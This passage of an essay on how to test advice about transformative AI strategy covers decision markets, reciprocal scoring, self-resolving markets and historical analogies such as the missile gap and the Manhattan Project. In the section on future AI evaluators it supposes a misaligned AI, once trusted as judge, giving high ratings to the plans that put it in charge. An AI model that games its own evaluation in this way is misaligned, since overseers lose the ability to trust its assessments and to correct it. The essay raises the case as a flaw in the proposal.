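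Nobody should believe a government that promises to make a decision about transformative AI partly at random. Suppose one plan carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and another carries 30%. Choosing the second plan 1% of the time would raise the overall risk by 0.2 percentage points, and no government could defend doing that to keep its advisers honest. Chen and colleagues themselves call this kind of randomising "certainly not ideal and possibly noncredible". It also fixes only the advisers' incentives, since the government would still get a single result, perhaps too late to use.

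A laboratory could randomise much smaller decisions. For example, it might choose between two ways of monitoring its AIs, both of which it considers safe enough, on each of 200 internal projects a year. If it randomly overruled its adviser one time in ten, it would get about 20 results a year from options the adviser had opposed. Because chance picked those projects, it could also compare the two methods without worrying that the adviser had sent the harder projects to one of them. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated repeated choices of this kind, where the decision maker sees only the result of the option it takes. Their simulated agents learned from scores given under rules like those of Chen and colleagues.

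Such a record would be good evidence of how well an adviser judges monitoring methods, but weaker evidence of how well they judge a pause or a treaty, because the official would again have to assume that skill in one area carries over to another.

### Asking for a recommendation instead

Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can get honest advice without randomising by asking a single expert to recommend one option, rather than forecast every option, and paying according to the result. In their example, the company offers the expert a share of its profit. The expert then expects to earn the most by recommending the best option for the company, so the company can follow the recommendation. This works for any decision maker who wants to maximise an expected value, and for some others.

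The method does not extend to several experts, and it requires somebody to observe the result and pay the expert accordingly. An adviser on AI can't be paid a share of the long-term outcome. Most advisers already have some stake in the result, because they would suffer from a catastrophe along with everyone else, but many also have an interest in one of the options. Chen and colleagues assume that the expert has no such interest. If an adviser owns shares in a company that would lose its lead by pausing, the payment for good advice would have to outweigh that interest.

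Even if the payment works perfectly, it only gets the adviser to recommend what they think is best. The decision maker still learns nothing about the rejected options, and the adviser may be wrong about them.

### Well calibrated about one path

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a recent paper, suggests how long such mistakes can last. It models a market in which every firm lets an AI choose its business model from an enormous but finite list of options. In every period, each AI forecasts each option's consequences a limited number of steps ahead and picks the option with the highest forecast value. It then updates its forecasts from the result, but it has no results from the options it didn't pick.

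The main theorem is that the market almost surely settles into a self-confirming equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each AI makes the best choices available according to its own forecasts, and those forecasts are almost perfectly accurate about the events the firm experiences. But its forecasts about options it has never tried can be badly wrong, and it may never correct them because they give it no reason to try those options.

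In the paper's worked example, two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as they produce more. Each AI can choose a low, medium or high output. The table compares the profit an AI expects from each output at the start with the profit it would make if its rival kept output low. The last column leaves out random noise that the example adds to prices.

| Output | Expected profit at the start | Profit if the rival's output stays low |
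| --- | --- | --- |
| Low (22.5) | 837 | 1,013 |
| Medium (30) | 778 | 1,125 |
| High (45) | 534 | 1,013 |

Both AIs choose low output because it has the highest expected profit. The results are better than they expected, so they keep choosing it, and their forecasts for low output become very accurate. Neither finds out that medium output would earn more, at least until the rival reacted. (The mistake happens to suit both firms. If they both switched to medium output, each would earn only 900, and their customers would pay less.)

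This is a theoretical result, and its assumptions favour the AIs. They can consider trillions of options, they update correctly, they see a new result every period, and their list of theories includes the true explanation of what they observe. If errors about untried options can persist under these conditions, they should persist more easily in AI strategy, where feedback is rarer and slower.

An AI adviser might always tell its company to move fast because it believes a rival would overtake it within weeks of any pause. After three years, the adviser might have an excellent Brier score on its forecasts about product launches, revenue and the rival's next model, but none of those forecasts would test its belief about pausing. An official reviewing the record would need to check which options the company had tried, as well as how accurate the forecasts had been.

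The paper acknowledges that people can get stuck in the same way, citing earlier research on managers who invested too little in improving their processes because they learned only from what they had already done. In the model, a human manager can break the pattern by adding a new option to the AI's list, which starts a new round of learning. But the more profitable the current arrangement is, the less reason the manager has to do so. The paper's most disputable assumption is that present AIs can't notice that their list is incomplete, and the paper leaves open whether future systems will be able to. An AI that could extend its own list would still have to try an option to get a result from it.

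### Predicting other forecasters

Some questions will be answered too late to reward anyone for a good forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that forecasters cannot be calibrated on artificial general intelligence directly, and that extending methods based on track records to long-range questions remains an open problem. Evaluators can check an adviser's answers for consistency without waiting for the outcome, but consistent answers may all be wrong.

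Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed rewarding forecasters for predicting one another. Their method has four steps:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records on ordinary questions and divide them into two teams that don't communicate.
2. Everyone forecasts an outcome as things stand, and again on the assumption that some policy takes effect immediately and nothing else changes.
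3. Each forecaster earns more the closer their answers are to the median answer of the other team.
4. The organisers subtract one forecast from the other to estimate the effect of the policy.

The second step is meant to avoid the problem with the conditional forecasts about an international pause on AI research. Those forecasts mixed the effect of a pause with what its adoption would reveal about the world. Asking about a policy that starts immediately, with all else equal, gets closer to what a decision maker needs to know.

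The third step replaces the truth with other people's opinions, so it needs more justification. The argument is that if the other team is skilled and working hard to find the right answer, the best way to predict their answer is to look for the right answer too. But Karger and colleagues recognise that people could also coordinate on something easier. They imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search. But if everyone knows that at least one of them will research the question properly, and expects thorough research to lead to the same number, they can only win if they all do the research.

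Private information causes another difficulty. Suppose everybody starts by giving a safety method a 10% chance of failing, and one forecaster has seen an unpublished experiment that raises their own estimate to 40%. They think there is a 20% chance that the other team knows about it. To get as close as possible to the other team's median, on average and in squared distance, they should answer

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%.

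The scoring rule gives these forecasters a reason to hide most of what they know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the experiment, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams would work for an obscure foreign article, which is their example, but not for a result an AI company is keeping secret, because all 50 people would probably miss it together.

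### How well it worked

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they would soon know. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win money. A second group could win by making forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win only by lottery.

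On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group rewarded for accuracy and −0.52 for the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters. The lottery group scored −0.34. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly but significantly better than the matching group, scoring −0.61 against −0.51. Both groups spent similar amounts of time on the questions.

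So the method seems to motivate people about as well as paying them for accuracy, at least over a few weeks. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, notes that the experiment differed from the method it was meant to test, because it was closer to scoring people against a fixed stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters also had a prize for accuracy on the real outcomes, an incentive that neither team has on a question nobody can resolve.

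A second study used the method as intended. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change that number. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives in 2020, more than 40,000.

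Agreement between the teams doesn't show that they were right. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the real figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Forecasters can misjudge the size of an epidemic and still rank policies correctly. The teams ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and later research broadly supported this. It gave less support to their view that a stay-at-home order would be the most effective single policy, though they were judging a stricter order than most of those American states introduced.

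After the study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, but they estimated the difference at only 15% on average.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A simple model shows what agreement between two teams can and can't reveal. Write each team's median as

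truth + *s* + *e*,

where *s* is an error that both teams share and *e* is an error of its own. Comparing the teams reveals something about *e*, but *s* cancels out. If both teams are 20 percentage points too low for the same reason, and their separate errors are only about 1 point, they will agree closely and both be badly wrong.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters by how close they come to a group's median, could penalise the better forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would reach Olympiad gold by 2025 was 2.3%. If the organisers had scored people against that median, an answer of 2.3% would have had a perfect score and an answer of 50% would have had a penalty of 0.23. AI did reach gold, so the Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.95 for 2.3% and 0.25 for 50%. The forecaster who answered 50% would have had to wait three years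 to prove the point, and on a question about 2100 nobody could prove it in time.

The tournament paid bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says these predictions may be an early sign of whether someone's long-range forecasts are reliable. Participants who were better at predicting others gave lower estimates of every risk. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

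These figures may mean that the people who best understood their opponents' arguments were less worried, a reading that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* finds plausible. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, which leads those with unusual views to predict others badly, whether or not their views are correct. If accuracy is measured in percentage points, worried participants could also look worse even if both groups were equally bad at understanding others. For example, if the typical answer is 3%, a person who believes 0.5% and expects others to agree is wrong by 2.5 points, while a person who believes 30% and expects the same is wrong by 27. Since short-range accuracy in the same tournament was almost unrelated to how worried people were, the pattern gives officials little reason to prefer the lower estimates.

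Another way to reduce the danger of shared error is to use several reference groups that are known to disagree. Karger and colleagues discuss a proposal to ask people to predict what each of four schools of thought about China would forecast. Someone advising on AI could predict the forecasts of both the sceptics and the worried. A good score would show that the adviser understood both sides, but not which side was right. That understanding is worth checking in anyone who claims that one side is confused.

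In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues wanted to use reciprocal scoring both to forecast existential risk and to judge ways of reducing it. Reciprocal scoring could improve those judgments by making people work harder and by cancelling out some of their individual errors. But the scores don't show whether the whole panel is likely to be wrong in the same direction, so an official who uses the resulting ranking still has to decide that separately.

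### Waiting for a better-informed judge

In reciprocal scoring, the other team may know no more than the forecaster does. One improvement is to compare forecasts with those of someone who knows more. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed such a market in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. They note that paying people just to agree with one another brings out only common knowledge. In their market, people forecast one after another, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. The market has a small chance of closing after every forecast. The last forecaster has seen the most information, so the organisers use that person's forecast in place of the truth. They pay earlier participants for moving the market closer to that forecast, and give the last few a flat fee.

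Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this market, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that participants would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information, and that each person's private evidence is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. Neither assumption fits the dispute about AI risk very well. The sceptics and the worried spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and still ended up far apart. Most people in the field also read the same papers, so their evidence is unlikely to be independent. A market on the question would reward whichever side made the last forecast before it closed.

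Ozzie Gooen, who develops forecasting and decision-analysis tools, has proposed having a future AI evaluate strategies recommended today. A person or an AI writes down a recommended strategy, and everyone agrees that the most trusted AI evaluator available in ten years will rate it on a numerical scale. They could also wait until an AI meets an agreed standard of trustworthiness. Forecasters predict the rating now. If they expect one plan to get 70 out of 100 and another to get 55, a decision maker can use those predictions immediately. The forecasters get their own scores when the AI rates the plans.

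This has some advantages over waiting for the outcome. The judge could account for luck, so it might rate a sensible plan highly even if the plan failed. It could also consider the options not taken. It would have ten more years of evidence and, if AI keeps improving, would probably reason better than anyone now alive. But like us, it could not observe what would have happened under another plan. It would have to estimate that, and forecasters would be predicting its estimate.

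The proposal also assumes that a judge will survive to rate the plans. Suppose a bold plan has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and would otherwise get a rating of 90, while a cautious plan has a 5% chance and would otherwise get 70. If the organisers cancel the forecasts whenever no judge survives, forecasters should predict 90 for the bold plan and 70 for the cautious one. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected ratings are 0.7 × 90 = 63 and 0.95 × 70 = 66.5, so the cautious plan rates higher. A wise judge would lower its rating of the bold plan to account for the risk, but might underestimate that risk because the catastrophe had not happened.

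A more serious problem is that the strategy may determine who judges it. If a company wins the race to superintelligence, its own AI could well become the most trusted evaluator. A misaligned AI that people trusted would presumably give high ratings to the plans that had put it in charge. Forecasters who expected this would score best by predicting those high ratings, and their forecasts would count in favour of the plans. The organisers could set the standard for a trustworthy judge in advance, but they would need a way to tell whether an AI had met it, which is one of the problems the strategies are supposed to solve.

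The judge would also need values, such as a figure for *w*, which is how bad it would be for a reckless rival to win in the six-month example. The judge could give a separate rating for each value of *w*, so that forecasters would have to guess only its view of the facts.

Forecasters could start with shorter intervals, predicting each year how the best evaluator available the following year will rate the current year's advice. After a few rounds, their record would show whether they can predict these ratings at all. Having later evaluators rate the same advice again would also show how stable the ratings are. If each new evaluator reversed the last one's verdict, there would be little point in acting on a forecast of an evaluator's verdict ten years from now.

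## What historical analogies can and cannot check

We can already see how past strategies turned out, and advisers on AI often argue from them. Someone who opposes a race to superintelligence might cite the late 1950s, when the United States hurried to build missiles in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

An argument from analogy has four steps. The adviser chooses one or more past cases, matches their features to the present, notes how they turned out, and uses the result to make a forecast or recommendation for the decision at hand. At every step, the adviser can steer the argument towards a conclusion they already hold.

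### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, studied how American officials decided to go to war in Vietnam in 1965. Drawing on interviews and declassified documents, he argued that they used analogies to reason about their decisions as well as to justify them in public. The analogies helped them judge what was at stake, which options were likely to work and how risky each one was. Khong found that three mattered most: Korea, where the United States had defended a non-communist South against a communist North; Munich in 1938, where Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia; and Dien Bien Phu in 1954, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French.

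The first problem with historical analogies is how people choose them. *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) quotes Khong as saying that people pick analogies "on the basis of superficial similarities". Korea and Vietnam, for example, were both divided Asian countries with a communist government in the north, and many of the officials who compared them remembered the Korean War well.

Checking whether two cases match on the relevant features is harder than noticing those features. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that major communist powers directed the Korean War, whereas the Vietnam War had local roots. If so, the two wars differed in the feature that mattered most, because pressure on outside powers would do much less to end a war that Vietnamese people had their own reasons to fight.

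The result of a past case is also open to interpretation. Korea was a success in that the South survived, but also a warning, because China joined the war when American troops approached its border. Officials who accepted both lessons had a reason to escalate gradually in Vietnam, and they did. Vietnam later became an analogy itself, and Hornstein describes two main interpretations of it, with different implications for policy in Afghanistan.

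George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned that America might fail in Vietnam as France had. Others replied that America was stronger than France and was not fighting to keep a colony. Those differences were real, but most officials examined the comparison with Korea less critically.

Sometimes the outcome of the past case is not yet known. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil. Citing a few years of AI development without a serious accident as a reason for confidence could be the same mistake.

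### Eight disputes with known results

Green and Armstrong suspected that people usually stop looking once they find an analogy that supports their forecast. They designed a procedure to prevent this and tested it in a study published in 2007. Experts read short, disguised descriptions of real conflicts, each with three to six possible outcomes. For each conflict, they listed as many similar cases as they could, wrote down similarities and differences, and rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10. They also chose the possible outcome closest to what had happened in each case. The researchers then applied a fixed rule, taking the outcome chosen for the most similar case as the forecast.

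For example, one expert compared a hostile takeover bid with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had succeeded at about the price first offered, so under the rule, the forecast for the new bid was the same.

The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
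| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile bid for a telecoms company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players demanding 55% of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer considering new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Neighbouring countries' dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
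| Nurses' pay claim | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts did only slightly better than guessing. Structured analogies reduced their share of wrong forecasts by 21%, from 68% to 54%. (Management Issues' *In a crisis ignore the experts* reports that role-playing reduced error by 47% in Green's earlier work.) For the takeover, even the structured forecasts did much worse than guessing, so most of the cases that experts consider closest can suggest the wrong outcome.

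The experts were better at supplying analogies than at drawing conclusions from them. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted their own analogies, and only 25% of those forecasts were right. Applying the rule to the same experts' analogies would have produced correct forecasts 45% of the time. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* reports that experts without a structured method did little better than novices on the eight conflicts.

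Accuracy was higher, at 60%, among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it comes from only 23 forecasts. Those experts may also have already been better forecasters, since the researchers compared different people and did not assign them to methods at random. The study covered only eight conflicts, so even the overall advantage is uncertain.

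The procedure should work best when there are many past cases and people who took part in them. Green and Armstrong retell how Daniel Kahneman and some colleagues were designing a school curriculum and expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked the most experienced colleague about similar projects. The colleague said that about 40% of those teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

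An adviser on AI could use structured analogies to forecast whether states will ratify a treaty within two years, or whether companies will keep to a voluntary pause. There have been many treaties and voluntary agreements, and people who negotiated them can describe what happened. No adviser has direct experience of a race to superintelligence, and hardly anyone alive worked on the first atomic bomb. An official should therefore trust the method more to predict whether states will ratify a treaty than to predict whether the treaty will prevent a catastrophe.

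### The missile gap

Nuclear history is a popular source of analogies for AI, and it also shows when strategists got feedback and what they did with it.

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States and could destroy American bombers on the ground. According to a history by Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the official estimate of February 1960 was that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The army and navy dissented, expecting about 50 missiles in all.

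These estimates suited the services that made them. A large Soviet force was a reason to buy the US Air Force more bombers and missiles, while a small one left more money for the army and navy. All three services worked from much the same data, and they lacked a source of evidence that did not depend on anyone's interests.

Satellites provided the evidence. The first fully successful reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights combined. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an intelligence estimate, lowered the estimated Soviet total to between 10 and 25 launchers. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear plans at RAND, a research organisation that advised the air force, later put the number at four, against about forty American missiles.

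The analysts had to show that something was absent. Suppose photographs cover half of the areas where missile sites are likely, and sites are scattered at random among those areas. If there are 20 sites, the chance that the photographs miss them all is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If there are only three, it is one in eight. Finding no sites in half the likely areas can therefore rule out a large force but not a small one.

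This reasoning works only if people agree on what a missile site would look like. According to Kaplan, intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. Anyone who believes that can explain away any photograph that shows no missiles. Even after the September revision, the air force's intelligence chief maintained that the Soviets had about 50 launchers.

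Secrecy prevented feedback from reaching other people who needed it. After 1958, contractors no longer received the national intelligence estimates. RAND's strategists saw mainly the air force's figures, and almost none of them knew that other agencies had lowered theirs.

The correction came before any nuclear war, but too late to prevent the American build-up. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* argues that fear of a missile gap plausibly brought forward the development and stockpiling of long-range missiles by about five years. The photographs showed that a forecast was wrong, but not whether building the missiles had made the United States less safe, because that depends on what the Soviets would have done without the build-up.

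### The race with Germany

Many of the scientists who called for an American atomic bomb did so because they feared Hitler would get one first. In June 1942, six months before physicists in Chicago produced the first chain reaction, Hitler decided against a full-scale programme. His advisers had said a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The Americans did not know about this decision.

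The United States could still have stopped building its atomic bomb when it learned that Germany did not have one. In November 1944, the Alsos Mission, a team sent to investigate German nuclear research, followed the advancing armies into Strasbourg. There, according to HistoryNet, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found papers that included letters from Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear scientist. Goudsmit concluded that month that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum. The first American test took place eight months later.

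The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project when he learned that the Germans had given up on building an atomic bomb. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he had been unhappy about the work for some time but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. According to the CERN Courier, few of his colleagues at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue.

By then, the project had other purposes. According to the Nuclear Museum, Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. News about Germany mattered little to the decision to continue for someone with that aim, but it removed the reason for taking part for scientists who had joined only to beat Hitler.

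The scientists' original advice may still have been sound. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) argues that the scientists were wrong about the race but surely right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. Even a modest chance that only Hitler would have atomic weapons could have justified a large effort. The discovery in 1944 is therefore a better test of the decision to continue than of the decision to start.

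### Wars that nobody has fought

The economist Alain Enthoven worked at RAND before he joined the Pentagon as a civilian adviser in 1961. He helped develop "controlled response". In *Military Vs. Civilian*, Enthoven describes it as a doctrine for conducting nuclear war, in contrast to an earlier "uncontrolled spasm response". In a well-known story, a general dismissed Enthoven's views because he lacked military experience, and Enthoven replied that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had.

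His reply undercut the general's claim to authority, but it applied equally to his own theory. A nuclear war can stay controlled only if leaders who have just lost a city hold back the rest of their weapons. Missile tests and exercises can show whether missiles work and orders get through, but not whether leaders would show that restraint. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what the weapons do to cities, but Japan had none to fire back. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Gregg Herken, a historian of nuclear strategists, called their debate a competition between "deeply held and often unstated beliefs". People can keep such beliefs for a whole career if no result contradicts them.

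Most of the Los Alamos scientists kept working despite feedback that they were not racing Germany. Enthoven, by contrast, had no feedback on how a controlled nuclear war would go, and more openness or humility would not have provided any.

The remedies differ too. When feedback exists but people may ignore it, they can agree in advance on what would make them stop, and give someone the authority to enforce that agreement. An AI company that says it is racing only because a rival is close behind could write down how far the rival would have to fall back before the company slowed down. If the company later found other reasons to continue, as happened in the Manhattan Project, at least the change would be obvious. A written commitment doesn't help with a question like Enthoven's, which needs a substitute for the missing result.

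### Learning from what almost happened

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz looked for such substitutes in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), an article about how organisations learn from rare events. They suggested studying each event in more detail and from more points of view, and treating what happened as only one of several things that could have happened. Near misses then become a source of evidence, as do hypothetical histories, in which people work out how events might have gone if some detail had been different.

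Near misses are ambiguous. A near collision between two airliners shows that collisions can happen, but it may also show that the pilots and controllers know how to prevent them, so an airline could reasonably become either more or less worried.

Suppose a country has had 20 false alarms, any of which could have started a nuclear war. If each had a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving them all was about 12%. If each had a 1% chance, it was about 82%. Survival therefore favours 1% over 10% by almost 7 to 1. But it favours 1% over 3% by only about 1.5 to 1, and that difference still matters a great deal, because the risk of war over the next 20 alarms would be 18% at 1% per alarm and 46% at 3%.

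So somebody has to judge how close each alarm came to causing a war, and people disagree even about the best-documented cases. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If each side was more determined to avoid war than the other realised, the odds were lower than he thought.

Intuition is not a very reliable guide to how close an event came to happening. In *Understanding “almost”*, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum found that people say something almost happened when a small change to its cause would have made it happen. But a small change can be very unlikely. A safety report should therefore include how many separate safeguards failed and how often each one fails, as well as how close the event seemed.

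Hypothetical histories rely even more on judgment. Belfield asks what would have happened if nobody had built nuclear weapons until after Stalin's death in March 1953. Perhaps the great powers would have found it easier to agree on international control. It is also possible that the first bombs would have been used in a later and larger war. A historian can check parts of each story, such as whether Soviet officials were willing to accept inspections in the mid-1950s, but the rest has no result to compare it with. (An AI system denied knowledge of later events could produce hindcasts, or predictions of known past events, but these can be scored only on the history that happened.)

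### What survivors can learn from their record

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record makes some catastrophes look rarer than they are. People estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes from how often these happened in the past, but the record they use can't include any event that would have prevented them from existing.

Suppose 1,000 planets have intelligent life, and a catastrophe strikes half of them. Intelligent life survives on one in ten of the planets struck, which leaves observers on 500 untouched planets and 50 damaged ones. Only 50 of those 550 planets, or about 9%, have a catastrophe in their records, although the true rate was 50%.

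*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues against the claim that this biases estimates of risk. A common version of the argument is that survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare. Suppose the catastrophe that adviser A gave a 10% chance and adviser B a 40% chance would have killed everyone. People then had a 90% chance of surviving if A was right and a 60% chance if B was right. If survivors take this into account, the evidence favours A by 1.5 to 1, exactly as it would for someone watching safely from another planet. This holds even though survivors were certain to see no catastrophe, whichever adviser was right.

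This reply seems right for an official comparing the two advisers, though philosophers still dispute how people should reason from their own existence. The reply doesn't make a single good outcome any stronger as evidence.

The argument probably matters less for analogies from the last century than for asteroids. A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed a vast number of people, but some historians would probably have survived. More ordinary kinds of selection are a bigger concern. People remember dramatic cases better than uneventful ones, and governments keep some of the most relevant records secret for decades.

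### Which analogy fits AI?

Belfield worries that people concerned about AI risk will one day become convinced that a rival is ahead in artificial general intelligence (an "AGI gap") and support a sprint to build it first. The rival might not be racing, in which case the sprint would mainly bring the danger closer. In 2022, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists drew the same lesson from both nuclear cases and was sceptical of warnings that America was falling behind China in AI. It added that software is harder to verify than traditional weapons. Satellite photographs of a data centre, for example, don't show what the model inside can do. The Bulletin also said that countries can fake progress in AI fairly easily.

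People who favour racing have their own examples. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts that after the Second World War, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb, and Groves expected it to take 20 years. President Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement, but they tested a bomb in August 1949. Belfield acknowledges this mistake, and mentions the naval build-up before the First World War as a possible case in which the estimates were right. He also describes how the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme, partly because it wrongly believed that America was cheating on a treaty.

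These examples can't show how often fears of a race are mistaken, because Belfield chose them as cautionary tales. A fairer test would first define a set of cases, such as every forecast by a major power's intelligence service of when a rival would get a new weapon. Researchers would then look up all the results, including the unremarkable ones. This might show whether such forecasts are usually too early or too late, but not whether AI belongs in the same set as missiles.

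Writers can describe even a single case differently. Ord (2022) calls the atomic bomb "something of a natural experiment" because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted it. Belfield says that Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious programme during the war. Both can be right, since a country can attempt a bomb with a small research effort, which would hardly count as a race. Ord also lists differences between the bomb and new technologies. The new technologies were not weapons, the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote, and companies might do much of the work instead of national programmes.

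Analysts can settle some of this by observation. Belfield defines a sprint as a project that costs about 0.4% of national output in its peak year, as the Manhattan Project did, and analysts can estimate whether China is spending at that rate. They can also measure how far its models lag behind, which Lifland and colleagues put at about seven months in August 2026. That gap is small enough to worry an American laboratory considering a six-month pause, but it doesn't show whether China would keep going if the laboratory paused.

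It might be more useful to ask how much the follower depends on the leader. The Soviets built their bomb within four years of the war partly by stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project, so the American program sped up the Soviet one too. This comparison is a poor argument for an AI pause unless Chinese developers rely heavily on American models and research, in which case slowing down in America would slow them as well. To look for such reliance, researchers could check whether Chinese progress slows when American companies publish less or secure their models better.

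The dispute over whether AI resembles a space probe, which Yudkowsky's post revived in 2026, can be tested in a similar but weaker way. With each new generation of models, observers can see whether developers found the serious faults before release or only afterwards. A long run of faults found before release would count against the comparison but could not refute it, because a fatal fault might still appear under conditions that no test had reproduced, as with the Mars Observer.

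## Small-scale trials: exercises, simulated worlds, incidents and early policies

People can test judgments about AI strategy on a small scale by acting out a decision before anyone takes it, or by trying it in a computer model. They can also study what happens when an AI system causes limited harm, or when a company applies a safety rule to a single product. These trials give results within hours or months, but they are all smaller than the situations an adviser wants to know about, so someone has to judge what would change at a larger scale.

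### Acting out a conflict

In 1999 New Zealand's government split up its electricity generator, and another company, Contact Energy, wanted to know how the new competitors would behave. It had its executives play the competitors' managers in trading simulations. The results were so different from what the executives expected of the market that they ignored them. One of the company's managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future", as they found out when ignoring it hurt them.

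The story comes from Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), which tested whether role-playing is more useful than those executives thought. Green used six real conflicts, most of which appeared again in the later work on structured analogies. Each player read a description of one role and then a description of the dispute. The players formed groups with one person in each role, put on name badges and negotiated, usually for an hour or less. Each group then picked its decision from a list, and the forecast was correct if it matched the real decision. Other people read the material and chose the most likely decision without role-playing. Twenty-one game theorists also made forecasts and could use whatever methods they liked.

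Green (2004) got much the same result in a follow-up with eight conflicts, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Method | Six conflicts | Five of those six | Eight conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-playing | 64 | 61 | 62 |
| Game theorists | 37 | 28 | 31 |
| Unaided judgment | 28 | 27 | 32 |

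The middle column, from *Role Play Works*, leaves out a case in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. The customers had no part in the discussion, so nobody had to respond to an opponent. The averages imply that game theorists were right about 80% of the time on that case, which accounts for nearly all their advantage over people using unaided judgment, even though game theory is about how people respond to opponents. In a commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, J. Scott Armstrong, whose earlier experiments supplied many of Green's results, argued that the study's design if anything favoured the game theorists. For example, they could skip conflicts, and nine of the 21 did.

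Most of the players were university students, and who played which role seems to have mattered little. In a case about a steel company's investment, Green cast "natural leaders" as chairmen and people good with numbers as finance directors or planners in eight groups. Five of the eight matched the real decision, as did five of the other nine groups. In the nurses' pay dispute, 18 of 22 groups matched the real outcome. Two groups that included professional negotiators and mediators talked for an hour and a half without agreeing on anything, though both then guessed the right outcome. So an official could probably learn something from a role-play without ministers taking part.

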